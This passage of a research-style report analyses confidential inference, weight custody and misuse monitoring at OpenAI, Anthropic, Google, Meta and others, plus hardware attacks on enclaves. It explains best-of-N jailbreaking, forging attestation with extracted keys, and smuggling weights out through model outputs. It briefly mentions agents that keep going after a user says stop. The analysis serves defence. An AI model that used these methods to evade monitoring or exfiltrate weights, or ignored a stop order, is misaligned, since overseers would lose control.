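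The developer would still depend on information from others to choose the right chips. The manufacturer certifies that a public key belongs to a genuine GPU, but the data centre's operator is usually the one who knows which building the GPU is in and which customer it serves. A false entry in the operator's inventory could put someone else's chip on the list. Governments might also want a say in which chips qualify if the data centre is abroad.

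A list of chips is also harder to maintain than a policy in a KMS. GPUs fail, and someone with access to the DEK has to wrap it for each replacement, so the owner can't encrypt the weights once and then delete the key. If someone steals an authorised GPU together with its wrapped DEK, the developer can't withdraw permission, whereas a KMS could refuse the next request. The list also doesn't check which program a chip runs.

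In 2025, OpenAI promised for its data centres abroad that nobody would gain access without its direct approval, which suggests that it would keep decisions about access for itself. Its job listing for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a core security team that covers key management, enclaves and confidential computing on GPUs.

### A proposed format for the rules

In September 2026, the confidential computing vendor OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for recording who may decrypt a model and under what conditions. The manifest is a signed file that accompanies the weights. It identifies the model and lists the hardware evidence a machine must provide and the approved measurements of the serving software.

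OPAQUE designed WCM for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, says that WCM "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the policy manifest. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the service must be set in advance to accept a specific manifest, since a requester could otherwise submit its own validly signed one. Requiring two signatures should make it harder for someone with one stolen account to change the policy. A custodian could still replace the key-release software with a version that ignores the manifest, so that software also needs protection, for example by running in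 its own enclave.

WCM also covers keys that a server has already received. The server must renew its authorisation at set intervals or else stop serving and wipe the key. Siddique acknowledges that this needs a suitable time source, and that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has left the machine's memory.

The public demonstration tests only the logic of the format. In Siddique's run, which used synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, the software released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for an unlisted measurement. According to Pogorelec, the demonstration runs in a single ordinary Python process, and the 91 accompanying tests use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That would be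 better evidence, but so far it is the company's own account. The specification is still a preview, and Siddique describes the tests as a self-test, not independent certification.

Pogorelec points out that better software can't distinguish a chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Such an attacker could sign a document containing any approved measurement and their own public key. A KMS that relied on that signature would send them the DEK, wherever the KMS was running.

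## Which confidential inference systems have frontier developers put into service?

The services that large developers have announced since 2024 mostly protect users, usually from the developer itself, whereas rules on key custody protect the developer's weights. OpenAI's service is the newest and is still a test.

### OpenAI's Private Inference pilot

OpenAI presented Private Intelligence, a two-part offering for businesses, at its DevDay developer conference on 29 September 2026. The first part, Private Inference, isolates a customer's data while the model runs. The second combines zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing, an automated search for misuse. Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request.

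On 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference. OpenAI had not yet published a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report. Faisal writes that businesses can register interest through a form, and that OpenAI is expanding its confidential computing capacity for a wider release.

The model processes prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". Faisal writes that prompts and responses stay encrypted during processing, which, taken literally, would mean homomorphic encryption. A TEE instead decrypts the data inside a boundary that OpenAI's staff should be unable to cross.

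This goes further than ZDR, which is a promise about storage. Under ZDR, an ordinary server still holds each prompt in readable form while the model works on it, so the operator could start logging prompts if it chose to or a court ordered it to. In 2025, in the copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never had their data.

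To start logging prompts in a confidential system, a developer would have to change the measured code, and the customer's software could then refuse to send prompts. OpenAI describes its controls as verifiable, and Faisal writes that outsiders can check the security of the hardware. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 mentions published code, a reproducible build or an outside audit of the pilot. Without one of these, customers would have to trust OpenAI's account of what the measured program does with a prompt.

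Of the three properties that OpenAI wanted from AI accelerators in 2024, the pilot is known to have only part of one:

- **Proof that the GPU is genuine.** OpenAI calls the environments attested, so some hardware signs a report. The news accounts don't name the chips or mention whether the GPU signs as well as the main processor. On Nvidia's hardware it would.
- **Weights encrypted until they reach the GPU.** Neither account of the pilot covers weights.
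- **A separate cryptographic identity for each GPU.** The accounts don't cover this either. OpenAI also wanted users' devices to encrypt prompts for the GPUs that serve them. The pilot may do that, or it may follow Nvidia's usual arrangement, in which a confidential virtual machine decrypts the prompt first.

OpenAI's Private Inference pilot is open only to business customers, whose data OpenAI already doesn't train on unless they opt in. The pilot excludes consumers, whose ChatGPT conversations OpenAI uses for training by default.

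### Looking for misuse without reading the prompts

A developer that can't read prompts can't easily notice when someone uses its model to plan a break-in. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to address this problem.

OpenAI already had automated checks that worked with ZDR, but they judged each interaction separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters how this can fail. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools would detect it (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Either conversation could come from a system administrator, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

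Another example comes from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If a filter stops 99% of requests, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A system that compares the requests with one another could detect after a few dozen that they are all the same request. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that drift from their instructions, such as one that continues after the user has told it to stop.

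Private Safety Processing works as follows, in OpenAI's description:

1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. In August OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. When they find one, OpenAI receives a signal that gives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert.
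4. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether it needs to act against the account. Its staff don't see the content, even after a flag.
5. The customer investigates with its own records, and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

"Zero retention" here means that OpenAI retains nothing it can read. The content must still be stored somewhere, because a system that kept nothing couldn't connect conversations from different days, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia considers the design entirely feasible, since security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, but expects it to be hard to verify. Customers also have to do the forensic work that a developer with stored logs could have done for them.

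OpenAI says that its staff hold no copy of the customer's keys. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that the company's scanning software still has to decrypt and read the data, wherever they are stored. If that software runs on an ordinary server, an administrator of the server can read whatever it has decrypted, so customer-held keys only protect the data between scans.

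A TEE could close this gap with the same mechanism that Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposed for weights. The customer would hold the key in its own KMS and set a policy releasing it only to a scanner with an approved measurement. The scanner would decrypt the records inside the confidential boundary, and only the alert would leave it. The roles are reversed from weight protection, because the customer owns the secret and the developer's program has to pass attestation.

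OpenAI may be building a similar system. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, argued in a conference talk that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safety guardrails without making human access routine (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. But OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing doesn't mention TEEs. The company promised a technical white paper for September, which customers would expect to cover where the scanner runs and what prevents OpenAI from changing it.

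### How much an alert can reveal

An alert deliberately releases information from the protected system, so its size matters. If OpenAI used 20 categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take 80 different values and carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 80, or about 6.3 bits of information. That is less than two letters of ordinary text, and far too little to carry a prompt.

Even a one-bit alert can reveal a lot if someone chooses its trigger carefully. An alert for "attempted cyberattack" reveals little about a bank's business, but one that fired whenever a prompt named a certain takeover target would reveal a great deal. So limiting the signal's size isn't enough, and customers also need to know what triggers it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed the specific criteria by late August, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Some secrecy is reasonable,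 since an attacker who knew the exact rules could avoid triggering an alert. One compromise would be to let an auditor read the rules in confidence and vouch for the measurement of the scanner that contains them.

The promise that no person looks also has an exception. US law requires developers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as such and has people review them, even for ZDR customers. A confidential system that followed the same rule would need a way to send flagged images outside its boundary. That path can be narrow and well documented, but it has to be in the measured code, and customers would have to trust that the detector sends out nothing else.

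### Anthropic's retention rule and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic initially dealt with the same problem by keeping the data. From 9 June 2026, it required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, the "Mythos-class", which include Claude Fable 5. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, both on Anthropic's own platform and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

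Under Anthropic's rule, its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can look when an automated system flags something, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the data or the law requires it to keep them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* puts the limit for flagged content at two years.

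Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and wrote in an August risk report that it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), with three options that customers can switch on separately (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). The first puts the stored data in the customer's own cloud account, for example in an Amazon S3 bucket. The second encrypts the data with the customer's keys. The third automates all of Anthropic's part of the review and sends any flags straight to the customer, whose own staff take over.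 Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic.

More than 100 organisations helped design Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, to which the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, said those eight had worked out who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). Many regulated firms have strict rules on who may see legal or market-sensitive material, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own people.

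Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. Its documentation for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, again required 30 days' retention unless Anthropic expressly allowed otherwise (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt*). Two weeks later, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

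EFS changes where the data rest. Confidential inference protects them while the model uses them. Suppose a bank with all three options switched on asks Claude to review a merger contract:

1. The bank sends the contract over an encrypted connection, and the server that runs Claude decrypts it.
2. The model reads the contract and writes an answer. On an ordinary server, both are readable in memory during this time.
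3. The record goes into the bank's storage account, encrypted with the bank's key.
4. Anthropic's monitoring software reads a rolling window of such records and sends any flags to the bank.

EFS covers step 3 and determines who receives the flags in step 4. An intruder who controls the inference server, or a dishonest administrator, could still copy the contract at step 2. Confidential inference would stop both at that step, but it would not by itself determine what happens afterwards, because a program inside an enclave can save prompts as easily as any other program.

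| System | While the model runs | Stored afterwards | Who learns of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Ordinary server protections | By Anthropic or the cloud platform | Approved reviewers at Anthropic |
| EFS, all options on | Ordinary server protections | In the customer's account, under its keys | The customer |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Ordinary server protections | By the customer, or by OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
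| Private Inference | Confidential computing | Depends on the other half of Private Intelligence | Depends on the other half of Private Intelligence |

The table lists "ordinary server protections" because neither company claims more for these products. Anthropic's announcement of EFS contains nothing about enclaves or attestation. It also doesn't connect EFS with the reference design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in 2025, so that design remains a proposal with no announced service based on it.

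The two monitoring schemes differ in who can act on an alert. Flagging misuse to the customer works well when a thief is using the customer's stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the traffic. But if the customer is the attacker, the flag goes to the wrong party. OpenAI's signal would still let it suspend the account. Anthropic says only that EFS requires no review by Anthropic employees, so EFS may or may not include automatic blocking. Anthropic can also limit the risk by choosing who is eligible, and a large bank is a less likely attacker than an anonymous account with a new credit card.

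In both schemes the provider writes the monitoring software and the customer holds the data. One customer quoted by Anthropic described the arrangement this way, saying that it keeps custody of the data while Anthropic operates the detection. This is an improvement for a firm that has to account for every copy of its records. But *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found no independent audit of either design. It also noted that neither company had addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

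### Apple's model and what Google built on it

Apple, Google and Meta had already gone further than this in consumer products. Apple set the pattern in June 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. The user's device encrypts a request for particular servers and sends it only if their software appears in a public log. The servers delete the data after answering and have no remote login that Apple's engineers could use to look inside. An outside company relays the requests to hide users' network addresses. Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can examine it.

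The log keeps Apple from running one program for inspectors and another for the public, and the relay keeps it from sending one person's requests to a specially altered machine. If nobody at the company can tell whose request is whose, an attacker who wants one person's data has to compromise a large share of the machines, which makes the attack much more likely to be noticed.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own TPUs for features too demanding for a phone, such as suggestions on the Pixel 10 that draw on the user's messages and calendar. The system hides the user's data from Google's staff as well as from outsiders. The phone verifies the first server before it sends anything, and each server in the chain verifies the next. As in Apple's system, third-party relays conceal the user's IP address, and the data is discarded after use.

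The protected CPU servers in Google's Private AI Compute use AMD's memory encryption. The TPUs had no confidential mode in late 2025, so Google relies on a hardened platform around them. This makes the system a large working example of a service on accelerators without their own trusted execution environment.

The security firm NCC Group assessed the system for Google between April and September 2025. It found that an attacker could in some conditions use timing to link requests to users despite the relay. Google rated this risk as low because the traffic of many users mixes together and obscures the pattern. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation software that could let an attacker make the service unavailable. Overall, it concluded that Google had limited the exposure of user data well, and that malicious insiders would have great difficulty seeing that data unless Google as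 an organisation decided to look at it.

Google designs the TPU, writes the server software, operates the data centre and owns the model. An individual employee faces many barriers, but no outside manufacturer attests to the accelerator, and outsiders have no binary to inspect. The user's phone performs a check against a value that Google supplies.

### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

Meta built Private Processing in 2025 to offer AI summaries and writing help in WhatsApp. WhatsApp's messages are end-to-end encrypted so that Meta can't read them, and summarising them on an ordinary Meta server would have made them readable to Meta. Users have to turn Private Processing on.

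A request for a summary of unread messages takes this route:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. It connects through a relay that another company operates, so Meta doesn't see the phone's network address.
3. The enclave sends its attestation document. The phone checks it and compares the measurement with a log that a third party keeps.
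4. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the enclave share, and sends them.
5. The model writes the summary inside a confidential virtual machine and returns it encrypted. The machine doesn't keep the messages.

Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs in their confidential modes, which is closer to what any developer could buy. Outside manufacturers therefore vouch for Meta's chips, but not for Google's TPUs. The third-party log also prevents Meta from secretly showing one user a different program from the one other users see.

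Judging by published results, outsiders have tested this system more thoroughly than Google's. Before launch, Trail of Bits found a configuration flaw that the phone's check in step 3 would not have caught. This suggests that audits are useful and that attestation provides less assurance when nobody has audited the system.

Meta's monitoring model, which checks the summaries in its own TEE, has a simpler task than the one OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on. A summary of a family chat is of little use in a cyberattack, and the model can assess each request separately. Meta therefore doesn't need a record from one day to the next and can delete the messages at once. A frontier model that writes code for days at a time is more useful to an attacker, and its developer has more reason to keep a history of requests.

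According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, users of all such systems still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the companies that run the relays, and the abuse monitoring. The forum post therefore rates these systems below true end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in the conversation hold keys.

### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere is much smaller than these companies and sells to businesses. Its Model Vault Encrypted, which runs in confidential virtual machines, has a similar aim to OpenAI's pilot. Cohere already sells the service and has documented how customers verify it, while OpenAI's version is an alpha. Cohere could use Intel and Nvidia hardware unmodified, and serve each model at a far smaller scale than OpenAI does. Its customers know whose signature they are relying on for the hardware, but they still have to trust Cohere's account of what the measured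 software does unless they can inspect it.

### Where the weights went

The developers of these services all promise that they can't read users' data, and none presents protecting model weights as a purpose of its product. OpenAI's 2024 post, by contrast, began with the theft of weights and treated the protection of users' data as a further benefit. The 2025 white paper also put the model owner's checks on the enclave ahead of the user's, whereas in the products the user's device checks the enclave.

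The reason is partly commercial. A hospital will pay for a system that hides its records, but it gains nothing from knowing that the model is hard to steal. It also matters that OpenAI, Google and Meta both own and run the models in their services. When they keep the operator away from the data, they are restricting themselves, and they need to show this to outsiders. A developer can protect its weights through its own KMS and doesn't need to tell anyone.

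A developer's silence about weights is therefore weak evidence that the weights are unprotected. A developer might encrypt them until they reach an enclave and never mention it, and some might prefer that attackers didn't know. The products could also protect weights as a side effect. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts that they will. A server that accepts no remote login and runs only approved software is harder to steal a model from.

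Confidential machines do little to protect model weights while they serve only a fraction of the traffic. OpenAI's pilot has a small group of customers, and the company says it needs much more confidential capacity before it can offer the service widely. Until then, most requests go to ordinary servers. If those servers run the same models, the same weights are in their memory, and a thief would steal them from there. By contrast, protecting a user's prompt requires securing only the machine that handles it.

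## What do the designs treat as hostile, and what must still be trusted?

A confidential inference system can protect weights or prompts only against the attackers its designers planned for. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the machines that run the enclaves, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker could be an employee or an outsider who broke in. The model owner, the data owner and the service provider also treat each other as attackers.

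The white paper takes its general aim from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The consortium wants to ensure that reading a TEE's contents while a program runs is no longer an "economically or logically viable attack." This is a lower standard than making it impossible, and whether a design meets it depends partly on the cost of an attack and the value of what the attacker could steal.

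OpenAI gave a less formal list of threats in 2024. It wanted encrypted weights to stay safe if an intruder took over the host or the storage. It also wanted to protect them from unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and from anyone who stole those people's credentials or recruited them. The list also included other customers of the same cloud, who might use a flaw in the platform to reach the weights.

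OpenAI didn't expect chips to stop all these people. It wanted data centres to have fortification, constant monitoring, a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, and rules that require two people to act together. It also proposed research into remote switches that could wipe a site's data after a break-in. OpenAI assumed that any single control might fail and wanted the others to keep working if it did. The white paper includes very little about guarding the building compared with its detail on the enclave.

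### Who and what each document trusts

In the table below, "trusted" means that the protection fails if the person or component misbehaves. "Untrusted" means that the design should hold anyway.

| | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Host software | Untrusted: the attacker may have "complete control over any machine" | Untrusted: weights stay encrypted in case of "host or storage infrastructure compromise" |
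| Cloud administrators | Untrusted: a compromised provider is in scope | Untrusted: weights must be out of reach of "unauthorized cloud engineers" |
| Physical access | Unclear: physical attacks are a listed risk, but some listed risks "may be considered to be out-of-scope" | Untrusted: the post names "datacenter technicians" and asks for physical controls |
| Chip maker and firmware | Trusted: the system "relies heavily on the security of the secure enclave" | Trusted, with reservations: GPU protections won't be "flawless" |
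| Attestation signing keys | Trusted: the provider "must guarantee" that the root of trust is sound | Not addressed: GPUs should have unique identities, but theft of their keys doesn't come up |
| Enclave code | Trusted after an audit: the source must be open to "audit by all parties" | Not addressed |
| Build system | Untrusted if several parties can reproduce the build, otherwise trusted | Not addressed |
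| KMS | Trusted: it checks attestation and releases the key | Not addressed: "authorized parties" may decrypt, but the post doesn't say who authorises them |
| Links between accelerators | Not addressed: "beyond the scope of this document" | Not addressed: weights may be encrypted for groups of GPUs, with no mention of the links |
| Developer's own staff | Untrusted with users' data; trusted with weights, except for the most dangerous models | Partly addressed: research credentials are "potential attack surface" |

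The white paper treats the service provider as a possible attacker, but also relies on it to guarantee that nobody has stolen the attestation signing key and that the hardware measures code correctly. On a server with Intel or AMD chips, the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature, so the model owner can rely on a company other than the service provider. Amazon designs its own Nitro hardware and signs the attestation documents itself, so a model owner who uses Nitro Enclaves must still trust Amazon to some extent, however well the enclave works.

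The developer's staff also have two roles. A user who sends prompts to an enclave wants protection from them, but the same staff handle the unencrypted weights before provisioning and often control the key policy afterwards.

### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced risks. Systemic risks come from flaws in the components the system relies on, such as chips, hypervisors and ciphers. Introduced risks come from mistakes the developer or provider makes when putting those components together.

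Systemic risks include an accelerator flaw that lets an attacker load a second program and use it to read the first program's memory, and tampering with a server between the factory and the data centre. The company that builds the inference service usually can't repair such flaws itself, but it can watch for announcements and install patches quickly. For RAND's highest level, the white paper recommends a team of experts who look for unknown flaws in the components before attackers find them.

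The white paper's examples of introduced risks include an enclave that fails to turn on the accelerator's memory protection. Another is a build machine template saved while malware was running on the original, so every new build machine starts out infected. The remedies are security reviews, simulated attacks by experts, and several layers of defence. The missing password at NEAR AI and the bypass mode at Phala are also introduced risks.

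The line between the two groups isn't always clear. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list errors in how a KMS checks attestation signatures as a systemic risk, under cryptography. But if the model owner wrote the KMS, the error is the owner's, and no vendor patch will fix it.

### Weights outside the enclave and data between chips

Besides training and backups, the white paper leaves out fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies how a model works by examining its internal calculations. Both need access to the weights and may leave a copy on another machine. A developer could therefore follow the whole design and still have the weights stolen from a research cluster.

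The links between accelerators are the second declared gap. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose data on the unencrypted NVLink connections between Hopper GPUs. The reply confirmed that it could, but described practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment to decode its traffic is probably hard to obtain. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, which might slow the system or corrupt data enough for the customer to notice. According to the reply, Nvidia deliberately traded some security for speed in this mode.

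These obstacles make an attack harder, but whether they stop it depends on the attacker's budget and skill. Earlier estimates of the budget and skill needed to attack memory connections turned out to be far too high. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink offers stronger protection.

The host can also learn something from the connection between the processor and the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the content of the driver's commands to the GPU but not the data that organise the command queue, so the host can see some of the context around the protected data. The paper still calls the technology a major step forward, and it doesn't report that this leak exposes weights or prompts.

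### Copying a model through its answers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic require defences against attempts to "reverse-engineer and extract the model weights and architecture from the deployed model", but don't describe any such defence.

An enclave can't by itself prevent users from working out a model's weights from its outputs, because it has to send them those outputs. Suppose a single layer computes *y* = *Wx*, and a user can choose *x* and see *y* exactly. If *x* is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, *y* is the first column of *W*. With *m* inputs of this kind, one for each position, the user learns all *m* columns, even though the hardware has worked correctly.

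Large language models are much harder to copy this way. They have many layers with other operations between them, users can't set the inputs to the inner layers, and the service normally returns words instead of exact numbers. It is easier to copy the model's behaviour by collecting many answers and training another model to imitate them. This gives a rougher copy but doesn't require breaking into anything.

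A developer can limit how much each account may ask, withhold the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and look for systematic questioning. Confidential prompts make systematic questioning harder to detect, as they do any other misuse.

Answers could also carry the weights out directly if an intruder took over the model loader. Suppose the intruder could hide two bytes in each token. Two terabytes of weights would need

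2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 2 = 10<sup>12</sup> tokens

At 100 tokens per second, one conversation would take about 317 years, while ten thousand at once would take less than 12 days. A cap on total output would therefore protect a small deployment well, but a popular service produces so much text that it would need another safeguard alongside the cap.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Both documents trust the chips. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that cast doubt on that trust. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

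The attacks exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The processor computes

*C* = *E*<sub>k</sub>(*a*, *P*)

where *P* is the data, *a* the memory address and *k* the key. Nothing in the formula changes over time. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Someone watching the memory can't decrypt it but can see repetitions, and a pattern of repetitions can be enough to work out a secret.

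Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted this because their encryption varied with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel switched to a simpler method to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. At two bytes per weight, 512 megabytes holds fewer than 300 million weights, so the weaker encryption is part of the tradeoff for enclaves large enough to hold a frontier model.

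The table below also includes a software attack on AMD processors from 2026.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment | Rows of the trust table it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Physical access |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Physical access, attestation signing keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory; Nvidia's attestation indirectly | Under $1,000 | Physical access, attestation signing keys |
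| Root seed extraction (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Chip maker and firmware, attestation signing keys |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, a device that got past the software fixes Intel and AMD had issued after the same team's 2024 BadRAM attack. KU Leuven says that data centre maintenance staff, for example, could install it, and that the attack leaves no trace. This changes the physical access row for the affected servers, whose owners have to trust everyone who can open the machines.

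The WireTap attack reads encrypted memory traffic without altering it. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) puts the price of the setup at about $1,000, including the instrument that records the signals. WireTap extracted an attestation key from Intel SGX, so the signing keys are also less secure than the white paper requires.

The same line of research led to the TEE.fail attack. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues also recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the data on the wires to the memory modules. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment to read that data at around $170,000.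 Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

The attack requires control of the operating system as well as access to the hardware, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Pattern Labs and Anthropic already assume that the attacker controls the operating system.

### One stolen key, many false reports

TEE.fail's most serious result for confidential inference is a way to forge attestation reports. The team extracted the key that an Intel server uses to certify its other attestation keys, even though Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for any program, even one that wasn't running in an enclave.

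In one demonstration, researchers ran the front end of a language model without any TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They did this without breaking Nvidia's GPU, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. Paired TEEs, which the H100 needs, are exposed to this attack. Checking both devices is not enough unless something also proves that they belong to the same machine.

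*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist such attacks better, because someone has to install the device on the machine. But guarding the servers doesn't fully protect the weights if the KMS accepts the right measurement from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker who has copied the encrypted weights could buy a second-hand server, extract a signing key from it, and use that key to obtain the data key.

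The KMS can prevent this by accepting only particular processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest either a list of accepted chips, limited to those in physically secure places, or a check that the hardware is in a trustworthy cloud. They report that several blockchain projects are adopting one or the other. In 2024 OpenAI asked for something similar, a unique identity in each GPU, but for a different reason.

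Both remedies require trusting the data-centre operator again. That is acceptable for a developer worried about outside hackers, but the remedies help much less if the operator is the suspected attacker, which is the case confidential inference was supposed to cover.

### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope. Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. CyberInsider reports that the researchers also notified Nvidia, which acknowledged the findings. Nvidia's public position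 is less clear than Intel's or AMD's.

Schneier on Security objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to stop. The chip makers can answer that their technical documents had excluded it for years. Both points are fair, but a model owner has to plan around the documents. For its top two levels, RAND asks for a TEE that protects against physical attacks, and on this evidence the affected Intel and AMD servers don't meet that requirement.

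*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone, without a physical attack. They exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on its security processor, then used a second flaw to read the secret.

AMD's chips derive the key that signs attestation reports from this secret and the firmware's version numbers. Someone who has the secret can derive the key for newer firmware than the machine is running and sign a report that shows the chip as fully updated. A KMS can normally refuse machines with old firmware, but to stop this attack, it would have to reject the affected processors, or at least any that an attacker might have controlled.

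### Could Anthropic's cloud providers reach its weights?

The question of physical access led to a dispute on the forum LessWrong in the autumn of 2025 over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more capable. Anthropic had activated the policy's third level, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Anthropic promised in the RSP that, at this level, the weights would be strongly protected against several groups, including "corporate espionage teams".

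Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. The argument of Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, went as follows:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude in many regions, so its weights were probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
2. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team nearly unlimited access to the machines, and could have the access logs changed.
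3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
4. The RSP made no exception for espionage teams at Anthropic's own cloud providers.

For the third step, Habryka cited the white paper. Most of its recommendations weren't standard practice in data centres, and its timing and framing suggested to Habryka that Anthropic's providers didn't yet meet them.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. Clinton couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said instead that the attack was outside the policy's scope. An update of 14 May had excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom the RSP defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

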